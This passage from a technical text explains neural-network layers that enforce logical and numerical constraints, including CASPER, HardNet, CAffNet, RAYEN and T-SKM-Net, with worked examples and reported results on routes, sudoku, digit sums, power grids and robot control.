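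KLay is designed for circuits whose sums have no weights, like those for the semantic loss, and Maene and colleagues expect it to help less with densely weighted circuits. For weighted circuits, *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) reports training 10 to 100 times faster than earlier systems, with two to five times less memory.

Faster evaluation does not make the circuits smaller. In Maene and colleagues' tests on adding two handwritten numbers, the circuit had 776 nodes for one-digit numbers, 12,660 for two digits and 1,015,867 for three. Ahmed and colleagues give 10¹⁰ as the size of their Warcraft circuit, about 9,000 times the KLay figure for a grid of the same dimensions. Storing a four-byte number for each of 10¹⁰ nodes would take 40 gigabytes per map, so the larger figure may count something other than nodes, or the two groups may have encoded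 the paths differently.

A circuit that is too large usually causes trouble before training, when the compiler runs out of time or memory. Lazzari and colleagues gave a standard compiler ten minutes per ontology, and it failed on some with at most 25 kinds of things and 25 relations. A developer can get an earlier warning by adding the requirements in small groups and recording the circuit's size after each group. If the size multiplies each time, the full set will probably not compile. The developer can then try another compiler or another grouping of the labels, since both affect the size.

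A circuit that compiles can still be too large to train with. Memory use grows with the number of nodes times the number of examples processed together, so the 1.11 million nodes above need about 0.57 gigabytes for 128 examples, before counting the gradients. Processing fewer examples at once reduces this but doesn't help if the circuit is too large for even one example. Konathala and colleagues found that the layer exceeded their time limit on tasks with many interacting variables.

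## Handling many variables with many values

Constraint layers that work for 41 driving labels can fail on puzzles, routes and sums. A 9-by-9 sudoku has 81 cells with nine possible values each, so there are 9⁸¹ (about 2 × 10⁷⁷) ways to fill the board, of which 6.67 × 10²¹ are valid. The rules amount to only 810 statements that two particular cells must differ, but according to *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), exact compilers cannot turn them into a circuit of manageable size in a reasonable time.

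Most compilers also accept only yes-or-no labels. Sudoku then needs 729 labels, such as "the first cell is a 7", and each cell needs 37 clauses to state that exactly one of its nine values applies. That makes 2,997 clauses, not counting those for the rules of the game.

### What approximate methods give up

Many methods handle large problems by estimating probabilities instead of computing them exactly. Scallop, a logic programming language that works with neural networks, keeps only the most probable ways of reaching an answer. For example, if two handwritten digits add up to 9, there are ten possible pairs, from 0 + 9 to 9 + 0. If a program keeps only the three most probable pairs, the other seven contribute nothing to the probability or the gradient.

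*A-NeSI* (2022) replaces the calculation with a second neural network that learns to predict the result. This is fast, but the second network makes errors of its own.

*CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) splits the calculation into parts and compresses the table of results for each part. The compressed table stores a small matrix for each value of each variable, rather than a number for every combination of values. Multiplying the matrices for the values in a combination gives its approximate entry. Choi and colleagues report high accuracy on tasks with more than a thousand inputs.

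CTSketch multiplies the probabilities of a sudoku's parts as if they were independent, even though the parts overlap, because every cell belongs to a row, a column and a box. For the traffic lights, the same shortcut gave 0.215 instead of 0.304. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* proposes multiplying the compressed tables themselves, which preserves the dependencies, and compressing the product again when it gets too large. On six tasks, the resulting estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier methods. But a compressed table no longer consists of exact zeros and ones, so a forbidden combination can end up with a small positive value.

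The guarantee can also be lost when the program chooses the output. When Konathala and colleagues tested Scallop on routes, the rules affected only its training. After training, the program picked the best label for each part of the map separately, so the route was not guaranteed to be connected.

Some approximate methods give consistent outputs on some tasks. If a network reads two digits as 3 and 5 and an ordinary program adds them, the total is 8, which is consistent with those readings even if both are wrong. Scallop and CTSketch work this way on sums. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) also discusses an extension of A-NeSI that guarantees consistent solutions.

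### Correcting one variable

CASPER, a layer that Konathala and colleagues introduced in 2026, keeps the guarantee without using probabilities for whole combinations. Its clauses can refer to sets of values, so a sudoku cell remains one variable with nine values.

Suppose a variable has three values with scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the requirements allow only the first. CASPER has to make the first value the highest-scoring one. It finds every value that scores at least as high, here only the second, and averages the scores of those values and the allowed one. A small margin, 0.01 in this example, then separates the winner from the rest:

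- the first value gets (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.405
- the second value gets 0.405 − 0.01 = 0.395
- the third value stays at 0.2

In general, let t be the allowed value with the highest score s_t, let ε be the margin, and let A be the set of other values that score at least s_t − ε. If A contains m values, then

*new score of t = (s_t + sum of the scores in A + mε) / (1 + m).*

Every value in A gets t's new score minus ε, and all other values keep their scores. The total stays at 1. t's new score is at least s_t, because it is an average of s_t and numbers no smaller than s_t. Every value outside A scores less than s_t − ε, so t now has the highest score. If the highest-scoring value was already allowed, the layer changes nothing.

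The formula does not always make the smallest possible correction. Suppose the allowed value scores 0.1 and the others 0.7 and 0.2. Ignoring the margin, the nearest admissible scores are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but the formula averages all three values and gives each one third. Finding the nearest scores requires sorting, which is slow on a graphics processor. In a test on sums of 256 digits, a version of CASPER that used a general-purpose solver took 815 seconds per pass through the training data, compared with 62 seconds for the version that used the formula.

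Konathala and colleagues prove that the formula and the exact projection always select the same value, the one with the highest raw score among those the requirements still allow. The corrected scores therefore matter only during training, and afterwards the layer simply picks this value.

### Correcting many variables in order

With several variables, CASPER compiles the requirements and then corrects the variables in a fixed order, as CCN+ does with labels. The compilation differs because a conflict can involve more than two rules. Suppose a network predicts who will attend a meeting and on which day, under three rules:

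- if Ana attends, the day is Monday or Tuesday
- if Ben attends, the day is Tuesday or Wednesday
- if Carla attends, the day is Monday or Wednesday

Any two of Ana, Ben and Carla have a day in common, but all three do not. With yes-or-no labels, the compiler only has to look for pairs of rules that conflict, but with more values it has to look for any group of rules whose allowed sets have no value in common. In this example, it eliminates the day variable and adds the rule "at least one of Ana, Ben and Carla does not attend".

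If the network scores attendance at 0.9 for Ana, 0.8 for Ben and 0.6 for Carla, and the layer processes them in that order, it accepts Ana and Ben. The added rule then excludes Carla, and the day has to be Tuesday. Without that rule, the layer would have accepted all three, leaving no possible day.

The guarantee then follows much as it does for CCN+, but it does not depend on a threshold, because the decision rule picks the highest score.

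CCN+ passes corrected scores from one label to the next, whereas CASPER passes on only the chosen values. In CASPER, an unnecessarily large correction therefore can't affect later variables, although the order of the variables still affects the output.

### Why compilation can still fail

To eliminate a variable, the compiler may have to check every combination of values of the earlier variables that share a clause with it. This includes clauses that the compiler added along the way. Suppose there are r clauses and n variables with at most k values each, and no variable shares clauses with more than w earlier ones. Konathala and colleagues prove that the compilation time is at most proportional to

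*(r + n) × k^(w + 1).*

How the variables are connected matters more than how many there are, as with the treewidth of a circuit's requirements. A chain of a thousand variables compiles easily, but in sudoku each cell shares a row, column or box with 20 others, so the last cell alone involves up to 9²⁰ (about 10¹⁹) combinations of their values.

Routes have the same difficulty if the variables record which parts of the map the route uses, because w then grows with the width of the map. Konathala and colleagues instead describe a route as a list of steps, with one variable for the position at each step. Each position must be next to the previous one, so w = 1 for a map of any size. A route that arrives early stays at the goal for the remaining steps.

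This formula also allows walks that visit the same cell twice. Ruling them out would link every step to every other step and make compilation impractical again. Instead, a program removes the loops afterwards, which leaves a connected route. The researchers computed all scores on these routes.

They also removed cells that the walk could not occupy at a given step, such as those too far from the start or the goal. On a 30-by-30 map, this reduced compilation time from 32 hours to 16 minutes. Writing the requirements in this case took a lot of problem-specific engineering, although Konathala and colleagues say that CASPER needs none beyond that step.

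### Results on Warcraft maps

The main test used the Warcraft task from the experiments on semantic probabilistic layers, with 10,000 training maps and 1,000 test maps of each size. A valid route is optimal if no other route has a lower total cost. The researchers stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example. The figures are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Valid, 12×12 | Optimal, 12×12 | Valid, 30×30 | Optimal, 30×30 |
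|---|---|---|---|---|
| unconstrained network | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| Scallop | 66.1% | 63.6% | timed out | timed out |
| CTSketch | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| semantic probabilistic layer | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CASPER, added only after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
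| CASPER, removed after training | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |

On the large maps, CASPER was the only method that guaranteed a valid route and finished in time. But nearly 88% of its routes were not optimal, and only 40.5% came within 10% of the lowest cost, compared with 91.4% on the small maps.

Konathala and colleagues attribute the poor routes to the network's scores. In a related experiment on the large maps, they ran an exact search on a similar network's scores, and it found the optimal route 6.3% of the time, compared with about 7% for the layer. However, the search covered only routes that never turn back up or left, so a better search might still help.

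The last two rows of the table show that almost all the benefit comes from applying the layer to the finished network, as one would expect from a layer that picks the best allowed value at each step. A developer can therefore add CASPER to an existing network without retraining it. However, removing the layer from a network that trained with it makes the network perform about as badly as an unconstrained one.

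CASPER's developers ran the comparison, and they gave every method that used the full route rules, except CTSketch, the same step-by-step description, which suits CASPER. For the semantic probabilistic layer, this meant a separate yes-or-no label for every possible move at every step. Ahmed and colleagues had used one label per map cell, 144 in all, and their layer ran on maps of this size. It got 78.2% of routes exactly right, compared with 73.9% for CASPER. The two experiments differ in their details, so these figures don't show that the older layer is more accurate, but the time-out is better evidence of a problem with the step-by-step description than of a limit of the layer in general.

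Konathala and colleagues also left out methods in which the network predicts the cost of crossing each cell and an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the route. The resulting route is always valid and has the lowest total predicted cost. They call this a strong alternative that solves a different problem, since their network has to predict the route itself. For someone who only needs good routes, it is the obvious method to try first.

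### Sums of up to 1,024 digits

In the second test, networks read n handwritten digits and gave their total. CCN+, the semantic probabilistic layer and DeepProbLog, an older system that computes exact probabilities, handled two digits but timed out at 16. The table gives the percentage of correct totals for the methods that reached 1,024 digits. The last column shows how often a network that reads 99.5% of digits correctly would read all n correctly.

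| Digits | CASPER | CTSketch | A-NeSI | Every digit right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.9% | 95.0% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| 16 | 84.5% | 82.4% | 27.8% | 92.3% |
| 64 | 52.9% | 51.7% | 12.9% | 72.6% |
| 256 | 11.8% | 8.4% | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| 1,024 | 2.4% | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.6% |

CASPER can process 1,024 digits, but about 98% of its totals are wrong, because a few misread digits are enough to make a long sum wrong. The few correct totals probably include some where errors cancelled out, which would explain why all three methods score higher than the figures in the last column. CTSketch was about as accurate and took about as long, at 239 seconds per pass through the training data compared with CASPER's 240. CTSketch's totals also always match the digits it reads, so CASPER's guarantee is no advantage here.

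The ablation on sums agrees with the one on routes. Without the layer, the network read 98.8% of single digits correctly, but it predicted the total of 16 digits separately from the digits and was right 4.3% of the time. Adding the layer after training raised this to 84.0%, and training with the layer raised it to 85.8%.

A related task was to add two long numbers. DeepSoftLog, a logic-based system that computes exact probabilities on this task, got 77.8% of the sums of 15-digit numbers right, compared with CASPER's 73.7%. With 100-digit numbers, DeepSoftLog got 28.0% right and CASPER 13.8%. That lead is large, but it amounts to only about seven sums because the test set had 50. Konathala and colleagues attribute the lead to DeepSoftLog's hand-designed rule for carrying digits from one column to the next. But CASPER also worked column by column, so part of the difference may be that it fixes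 one value at a time while DeepSoftLog takes all the possible carries into account. With 256-digit numbers, DeepSoftLog timed out and CASPER got 0.6% right.

### Sudoku, where the guarantee is partial

Since the full sudoku rules do not compile, Konathala and colleagues applied CASPER separately to each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Each group has only nine cells, so its rules can be compiled. But every cell belongs to three groups, so removing a duplicate from a row can create one in a column. The guarantee for single groups therefore does not extend to the whole board. The published results don't include the share of boards that obeyed all the rules.

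The boards contained handwritten digits as hints. One network read the hints, a second filled in the board, and a third erased the cells that looked unreliable. A conventional solver then completed the board.

| Method | Board correct before the solver | Board correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A-NeSI | 18.9% | 70.0% |
| CTSketch | 25.2% | 81.0% |
| CASPER | 66.0% | 84.7% |

CASPER's large lead in the first column comes partly from the test's design, because the other two methods affect only training and don't correct the board. The conventional solver closes most of the gap, leaving a difference of about 18 of the 500 test boards between CASPER and CTSketch. When a fine-tuned language model filled in the boards instead, the gap shrank to 1.8 percentage points.

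### Other exact methods

Several other recent systems try to make exact calculations faster instead of avoiding them. The system in *XLOG* (2026) counts admissible outputs exactly on a graphics processor. It also uses a formal proof to check that the final circuit has the same meaning as the original formula, which protects guarantees that rely on the circuit from compiler errors. The paper does not compare the system's speed with that of Lobster, the most similar system.

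*DPNL* (2026) presents an algorithm that explores assignments of values only as it needs them, instead of writing out every way of reaching an answer in advance. The algorithm could be combined with faster hardware, since the two save different kinds of work.

These systems compute probabilities, mainly for training, so a developer who wants a guarantee still has to choose a final output that satisfies the requirements. They also can't reduce every problem to a manageable size, and *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* recommends choosing an algorithm that suits the problem's structure. For CASPER, a developer can check that structure before compiling by counting the earlier variables each variable would be linked to under a given order.

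## Projecting numerical outputs onto linear inequalities

The layers for labels and categorical variables choose from a finite list of outputs. A network that predicts doses, generator settings or steering commands produces numbers, and its requirements are usually inequalities. A constraint layer for such a network has to move the output, treated as a point in space, into the region where the inequalities hold.

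### The region and its nearest point

A linear inequality limits a weighted sum of the outputs. For outputs y = (y₁, …, yₙ), it has the form a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ ≤ b, or a·y ≤ b. Reversing the signs turns a lower limit into an upper one, and an equation is a pair of opposite inequalities. Several inequalities that must all hold can be written as Ay ≤ b, where each row of the matrix A contains the weights of one inequality. Both A and b may depend on the input, as when a dose limit depends on body weight.

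The admissible outputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If y and z are admissible, any point between them has the form ty + (1 − t)z. Its weighted sum is t(a·y) + (1 − t)(a·z), an average of two numbers that are at most b, so it is also at most b. The same holds for every inequality, so the point satisfies all of them. An "or" between inequalities can produce several separate regions, for which *ShardNet* (2026) proposes a different layer.

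If a convex region of this kind is not empty, every raw output r has exactly one nearest admissible output. Projection replaces r by that output:

*projection of r = the admissible y with the smallest ‖y − r‖²,*

where ‖y − r‖² is the sum of the squared differences.

Suppose a network divides a budget between two projects, and the two shares must sum to at most 1. The raw output (0.8, 0.6) exceeds the limit by 0.4. The shortest way to lower the sum is to take the same amount from each share, so the projection is (0.6, 0.4). For a single inequality there is a general formula:

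*y = r − a × max(0, a·r − b) / ‖a‖²*

In the example, a is (1, 1), b is 1 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the formula subtracts 0.4/2 = 0.2 from each share.

### Why one correction can undo another

If we also require that the first project get at least 0.7 and that the second share not be negative, the admissible region is a triangle with corners (0.7, 0), (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.3).

Correcting the sum again gives (0.6, 0.4), but the first share is too small. Raising it to 0.7 gives (0.7, 0.4), whose sum of 1.1 is again over the limit. Another round leads to (0.65, 0.35) and then (0.7, 0.35), which sums to 1.05. The excess halves with each round, so it falls below 0.001 after eight rounds but never reaches zero. The points approach (0.7, 0.3), which in this example is the projection. In general, correcting inequalities in turn leads towards some admissible point, but not always the nearest one.

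CCN+ avoided this problem for labels by fixing an order and working out in advance what later rules imply for earlier labels. C-DGM, a 2024 method for generating tables of data, does something similar with numbers. If it starts with the first share, the three rules together imply that this share lies between 0.7 and 1, so 0.8 can stay. The second share must then lie between 0 and 0.2, so 0.6 becomes 0.2. The result, (0.8, 0.2), is admissible but not the nearest admissible point. Min and Azizan (2024) point out in *HardNet* that if the requirements depend on the input, C-DGM has to recompute the implied inequalities for every input.

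### Mixing the corners

Every point in a bounded region with flat sides is a weighted average of the corners, with weights that are not negative and sum to 1. Every such average also lies in the region. Brosowsky, Dünkel and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks*, use this fact in a layer called ConstraintNet. The base network produces one raw number per corner, softmax turns these numbers into weights w₁ to w_M, and the output is

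*y = w₁v₁ + … + w_Mv_M,*

where v₁ to v_M are the corners. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on the three corners of the budget triangle, in the order above, the output is (0.79, 0.15). Softmax weights never quite reach 1, so the output can come as close to a corner as one likes without reaching it. This is a small drawback when the best answer is a corner, as it often is when the task is to minimise a cost.

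The region can change with every input. In one application, the network marks the eyes and nose in a picture of a face. A face detector supplies a box that must contain all three points, and another rule requires the eyes to be above the nose. The base network receives a description of the region as an extra input, because the same weights produce different points in different regions. During training, the program randomly selects a region that contains the correct answer, so the network learns to give the same answer whatever the region.

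Averaging the corners is fast unless there are many of them. If each of 20 outputs has a lower and an upper limit, the region has 2²⁰ corners, about a million. The method of Brosowsky and colleagues can use a separate layer for each independent part of the output, which reduces this case to 20 layers with two corners each. The outputs can't be separated this way if one rule, such as a limit on their sum, links all 20.

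### Solving an optimisation problem inside the network

A more general approach is to run an optimisation solver as the last layer. Amos and Kolter's OptNet (2017) solves quadratic programs, which have a quadratic objective and linear constraints. Projection onto linear inequalities is one such problem. Differentiable convex layers, such as those in the 2019 package cvxpylayers, accept a wider range of convex problems. The region must be convex and not empty, but it can be defined by any number of inequalities and can change with the input.

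To train through the layer, the program needs to know how the solution changes when the raw output changes. It doesn't have to retrace the solver's steps. At the solution, some inequalities hold as exact equations, and those equations determine how the solution moves. With only the limit on the sum, a raw output (r₁, r₂) that exceeds the limit has a projection with

*y₁ = (1 + r₁ − r₂)/2.*

Raising r₁ by 0.02 therefore raises y₁ by 0.01 and lowers y₂ by the same amount. The general version of this calculation uses the implicit function theorem. If the projected point is a corner, small changes in the raw output may not move it, so the gradient used in training can vanish there.

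The price is a full solver run for every input, during training as well as afterwards.

### Correcting several inequalities with one formula

HardNet replaces the solver with a formula. It takes inequalities with a lower and an upper limit, l ≤ Ay ≤ u, where either limit may be infinite, and computes

*y = r + A⁺[max(0, l − Ar) − max(0, Ar − u)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.*

The bracket lists how far each weighted sum has to rise or fall, and A⁺ converts these amounts into changes to the outputs. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying the formula by A adds the required amount to each weighted sum. A sum below its lower limit rises to that limit, a sum above its upper limit falls to that limit, and every other sum stays the same.

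Without the rule that the second share can't be negative, the budget example has only the limit on the sum and the minimum for the first share. The raw output (0.8, 0.6) breaks only the limit on the sum. HardNet lowers the sum to 1 and keeps the first share at 0.8, giving (0.8, 0.2). This output is 0.40 away from the raw output, while the projection (0.7, 0.3) is 0.32 away. Min and Azizan call HardNet's method a parallel projection because it moves the output parallel to the boundary of every inequality the output already satisfies.

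The formula requires AAᵀ to have an inverse, which it has only if no row of A is a linear combination of the others. A can therefore have no more rows than there are outputs. If the third rule is restored, the rows no longer meet this requirement, and HardNet would have to bring the sum down to 1 while keeping the first share at 0.8 and the second at 0.6, which is impossible.

CAffNet, which Zhao and colleagues presented in 2026, removes this limit. It relies on the fact that a few inequalities are enough to define any corner or side of the region. For n outputs, the layer leaves an admissible raw output alone and otherwise takes four steps:

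1. List every combination of at most n inequalities.
2. For each combination, treat its inequalities as equations and find a point that satisfies them.
3. Discard every point that breaks one of the other inequalities.
4. Output the remaining point that is nearest to the raw output.

There are six combinations for the raw output (0.8, 0.6) and all three budget rules. The points in step 2 of this table are the nearest ones that satisfy the equations.

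| Rules treated as equations | Point | Admissible | Distance from (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum = 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | no | |
| first share = 0.7 | (0.7, 0.6) | no | |
| second share = 0 | (0.8, 0) | yes | 0.60 |
| sum = 1, first share = 0.7 | (0.7, 0.3) | yes | 0.32 |
| sum = 1, second share = 0 | (1, 0) | yes | 0.63 |
| first share = 0.7, second share = 0 | (0.7, 0) | yes | 0.61 |

The output is (0.7, 0.3), the exact projection. At least one admissible point always remains after step 3. If the region has corners, they are among the remaining points, and Zhao and colleagues show that a region without corners still has a boundary piece whose points are all admissible.

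The layer doesn't have to use the nearest point in step 2. If A_c and b_c are the rows and limits of one combination, the full formula for its point is

*y_c = r − A_c⁺(A_c r − b_c) + (I − A_c⁺A_c)w,*

where A_c⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for every matrix, and w comes from a second trained network. The last term slides the point along the side of the region without leaving the equations. For a raw output of (0.9, 0.3), the projection is (0.8, 0.2), but w could slide it to (0.85, 0.15) if that made the prediction better. When w is zero, the layer computes the exact projection.

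A true projection changes smoothly with the raw output. With the sliding term, however, two different points can tie for nearest, so a tiny change in the raw output can make the final output jump. Zhao and colleagues note that this can make control commands discontinuous.

CAffNet's main drawback is the number of combinations of inequalities, because it has to compute a point for each one. With m inequalities, the number can reach 2ᵐ − 1. For 20 inequalities and 10 outputs, it is 616,665. A "lite" version uses only single inequalities and the largest combinations, which still leaves 184,776.

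### Scaling towards a point inside the region

RAYEN, the robotics method from Tordesillas and colleagues, needs one point p strictly inside the region, which a program finds before training. The layer draws a line from p to the raw output and stops where the line leaves the region:

*y = p + s(r − p),*

where s is the largest number up to 1 that keeps y admissible. For each inequality whose weighted sum grows along the line, the largest permitted s is (b − a·p)/(a·(r − p)), so the layer computes this ratio for every such inequality and takes the smallest.

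In the budget example, let p be (0.85, 0.05). The sum grows from 0.9 at p to 1.4 at the raw output (0.8, 0.6), an increase of 0.5. Only an increase of 0.1 is allowed, so s is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the output is (0.84, 0.16). Because the region is convex, every point on the line between p and this output is also inside it. The calculation is fast and exact for any number of inequalities, and RAYEN also handles some curved convex regions. But the output depends on p and is usually not the admissible point nearest to the raw output.

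Since the layer uses one fixed interior point p, it suits only requirements that are the same for every input. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) gives limits on a robot's motors and on the weights of an investment portfolio as examples. Avoiding an obstacle that moves relative to a robot would require a new interior point each time the relative position changed.

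### Repeating cheap steps

Several methods avoid both solver runs and restrictive formulas by applying a small correction many times.

In DC3, a 2021 method by Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, the network predicts some of the outputs, and the program computes the rest from the equations. The program then reduces violations of the inequalities by gradient descent, moving only in directions that preserve the equations. If the limit on the sum is the only constraint, the measure of violation is the squared excess. With a step size of 0.1, each step lowers the excess by 40%, so ten steps reduce the initial 0.4 to 0.0024. The remaining excess depends on the step size and the number of steps, and Min and Azizan report that both need careful tuning.

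Computing some outputs from the others can also fail for particular inputs. Min and Azizan give the equation xy₁ + (x − 1)y₂ = 1, where x is the input. At x = 0 it fixes y₂ and leaves y₁ free, and at x = 1 it fixes y₁ and leaves y₂ free, so the network can't predict the same output for every input and compute the other from it.

Πnet, which Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Pinet*, introduced, divides the requirements into two sets that are each easy to project onto. For the limit on the sum, it adds an auxiliary number t and replaces y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 with the equation t = y₁ + y₂ and the limit t ≤ 1. Projecting onto equations takes a matrix multiplication, and projecting onto limits for single numbers only means clipping them. The layer then repeats three steps, starting from some working point s:

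1. Project s onto the equations to get z.
2. Reflect s through z to get 2z − s, pull its output part towards the raw output, and clip the result to the limits to get u.
3. Add ω(u − z) to s, where ω is a fixed number between 0 and 2.

This is the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which *LMI-Net* (2026) also uses for inequalities between matrices. If the limits leave some slack, z and u both converge to the exact projection. For training, the program applies the implicit function theorem at that point, so it doesn't have to store every step.

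Grontas and colleagues list constraint satisfaction "by design" among the benefits of projection. In practice, the layer stops after a chosen number of steps and returns z, which satisfies the equations but may slightly violate the inequalities.

*T-SKM-Net* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first moves the raw output to a point that satisfies the equations, then makes only moves that keep them satisfied. At each step it draws a random sample of the inequalities, finds the most violated one in the sample, and corrects it with the formula for a single inequality. These corrections can undo each other, as in the budget example, but the violations shrink as the layer repeats the corrections. Zhu and colleagues prove that, on average, the layer moves the raw output at most √5 (about 2.2) times as far as the projection would. Each step takes little computation, but training memory grows with the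 number of steps.

### Nonlinear requirements

Many physical requirements are nonlinear. For example, a robot's position depends on the sine and cosine of its heading. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) handles such requirements by replacing each one with its linear approximation at the current output, correcting the output as HardNet would, and repeating both steps from the corrected output.

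For example, suppose a single output y must satisfy y² ≤ 1. At y = 2, replacing y² with its tangent gives 4 + 4(y − 2) ≤ 1, and projecting onto this inequality moves y to 1.25. The next two steps give 1.025 and 1.0003, so the violation shrinks quickly but doesn't disappear.

With several outputs and requirements, the step is

*next y = y − Jᵀ(JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹ v(y),*

where v(y) lists the violations, J contains the slopes of all the requirements at y, and ε is a positive damping number. Damping ensures that the inverse exists even when there are more requirements than outputs. It also shortens the steps, which helps because a tangent is accurate only near the point where it touches the curve. Without damping, every step would run parallel to the boundaries of the requirements that already hold, and with curved boundaries that can prevent the output from ever reaching the admissible region.

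Goertzen and colleagues prove that the sum of squared violations shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step, so enough steps will bring it below any chosen tolerance. The proof assumes that the requirements change at a limited rate, the slope of the violation does not change too abruptly, the damping is large enough, and the violation has no flat spots outside the admissible region. The requirement y₁² + y₂² ≥ 1, which keeps a point out of a circular obstacle, breaks the last assumption because every slope is zero at the centre of the circle, so an output that starts there never moves.

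### Exact satisfaction, tolerances and limits

These methods are all described as satisfying constraints, but the phrase is used in different senses. ConstraintNet, HardNet, CAffNet and RAYEN produce an output that meets the constraints, apart from rounding errors, after a fixed amount of arithmetic. A solver layer stops when the remaining violation is below a tolerance, which varies widely between solvers. In projection tests by Zhu and colleagues, the commercial solver Gurobi left violations of about 10⁻¹³ or less, while the free solver OSQP left up to about 10⁻⁴.

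The theorems for DC3, Πnet, T-SKM-Net and HardNet++ describe what happens as the number of steps grows. After 50 or 500 steps, an output may still be outside the tolerance, so the program has to check it and needs a fallback if the check fails.

*Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) describes an iterative layer that converges to the exact projection from inside the admissible region, so its output satisfies the requirement after any number of steps. Stopping early makes the correction larger than necessary.

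A developer can sometimes turn a tolerance into an exact guarantee by tightening the requirement. If the sum of the budget shares provably never exceeds its limit by more than 0.001, setting the limit to 0.999 keeps the sum at 1 or below. This doesn't work for equations, which have no slack, or when the tighter limits leave no admissible output. It also requires a proven bound on the largest violation, which T-SKM-Net's √5 result doesn't provide because it concerns the average distance that the output moves.

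### Results on optimisation problems and a power grid

Zhu and colleagues compared several layers on quadratic programs with 100 variables and 50 equations. The networks predicted the solutions, and the layers made them satisfy the constraints. A lower objective is better. The last two columns are for the problems with 150 inequalities.

| Method | Time, 30 inequalities | Time, 150 inequalities | Objective | Largest inequality violation |
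|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSQP, no network | 0.3 ms | 1.2 ms | −12.67 | 0.001 |
| OptNet | 71.5 ms | 560.0 ms | −10.22 | 0.000 |
| DC3 | 3.3 ms | 111.2 ms | −9.06 | 0.006 |
| T-SKM-Net | 1.0 ms | 1.8 ms | −10.24 | 0.000 |

T-SKM-Net was over 300 times faster than OptNet on the larger problems and reached about the same objective value. But OSQP solved the original problem directly, faster than any of the networks, and found a better solution, so there is little reason to train a network for problems like these.

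The power-grid test is closer to practice. The network had to choose each generator's output to minimize cost in a standard model grid with 118 connection points. Supply had to match demand at every point, and no generator or line could exceed its capacity. The cost gap in the table is the largest difference in cost between the network's solutions and those found by pandapower, an ordinary software package for power grids.

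| Method | Time per case | Largest cost gap | Largest equation violation | Largest inequality violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pandapower | 141.08 ms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| network alone | 0.29 ms | 0.035% | 0.2997 | 0.0006 |
| DC3 | 52.15 ms | 0.0026% | 0 | 0.0004 |
| T-SKM-Net, added after training | 4.27 ms | 0.0025% | 0 | 0 |
| T-SKM-Net, also used in training | 5.25 ms | 0.0008% | 0 | 0 |

The network alone came very close to the lowest cost, but its plans did not balance supply and demand. T-SKM-Net corrected this and was still more than 25 times faster than pandapower. The zero violations reported for T-SKM-Net mean violations within a tolerance of 0.001. DC3's inequality violation of 0.0004 is also within that tolerance, but the published comparison marks it as a violation.

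The speed advantage may also be smaller than it looks, because this problem is a quadratic program too and the grid comparison did not include OSQP. The equations are a linear approximation of how power flows through a grid, so a plan that satisfies them could still overload a real line.

### Results on robot control

Min and Azizan trained a controller for a simulated wheeled robot that had to avoid two oval obstacles. For each obstacle, they used a control barrier function, a function h of the robot's state that is positive when the robot is at a safe distance. They required that h never fall faster than a fixed multiple of its current value, so the robot must slow its approach as it nears the obstacle. The robot's two commands set how quickly its speed and turning rate change, and the rate at which h changes is a linear function of these commands. Each obstacle therefore gives one linear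 inequality on the commands, with coefficients that depend on the robot's current state.

The cost in the table combines distance from the goal with control effort, and the violations add up over each route.

| Controller | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| network alone | 421.92 | 157.62 | 0.23 ms |
| network with penalty | 480.10 | 6.92 | 0.22 ms |
| DC3 | 480.21 | 6.86 | 15.71 ms |
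| HardNet | 518.85 | 0.00 | 2.71 ms |
| conventional controller with projection | 948.32 | 0.00 | 579.29 ms |

The cost of HardNet's routes is 8% higher than for the network with a penalty, a modest increase for removing every violation. The conventional controller was designed without accounting for the obstacles, and a solver projected each of its commands onto the set of safe commands. This kept the robot safe but let it react only at the last moment, while the trained network could plan its route around the obstacles. The violations in the table are not necessarily collisions, because the barrier requirement is stricter than avoiding collisions.

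Enforcing requirements can also improve accuracy when they contain information that the training data lack. In another test, Min and Azizan trained a network to learn a curve from 50 points with inputs between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested it on inputs from −2 to 2. HardNet had a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the network alone, because the limits on the curve also applied where there were no training points.

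Because HardNet allows no more rows than outputs, a robot with two commands can have at most two such obstacles. Zhao and colleagues tested a two-command robot with three obstacles and added limits on its position, heading and commands. As expected outside its conditions, HardNet broke 2.6% of the inequalities, the same share as a network trained with a penalty. CAffNet broke none, but its average cost was 8.6 × 10⁵, compared with 4.5 × 10⁵ for HardNet, whose robot ran into obstacles. When the researchers added CAffNet's layer only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle before reaching the goal. So although CASPER worked almost as well without training through the layer, that result doesn't carry over to robot control.

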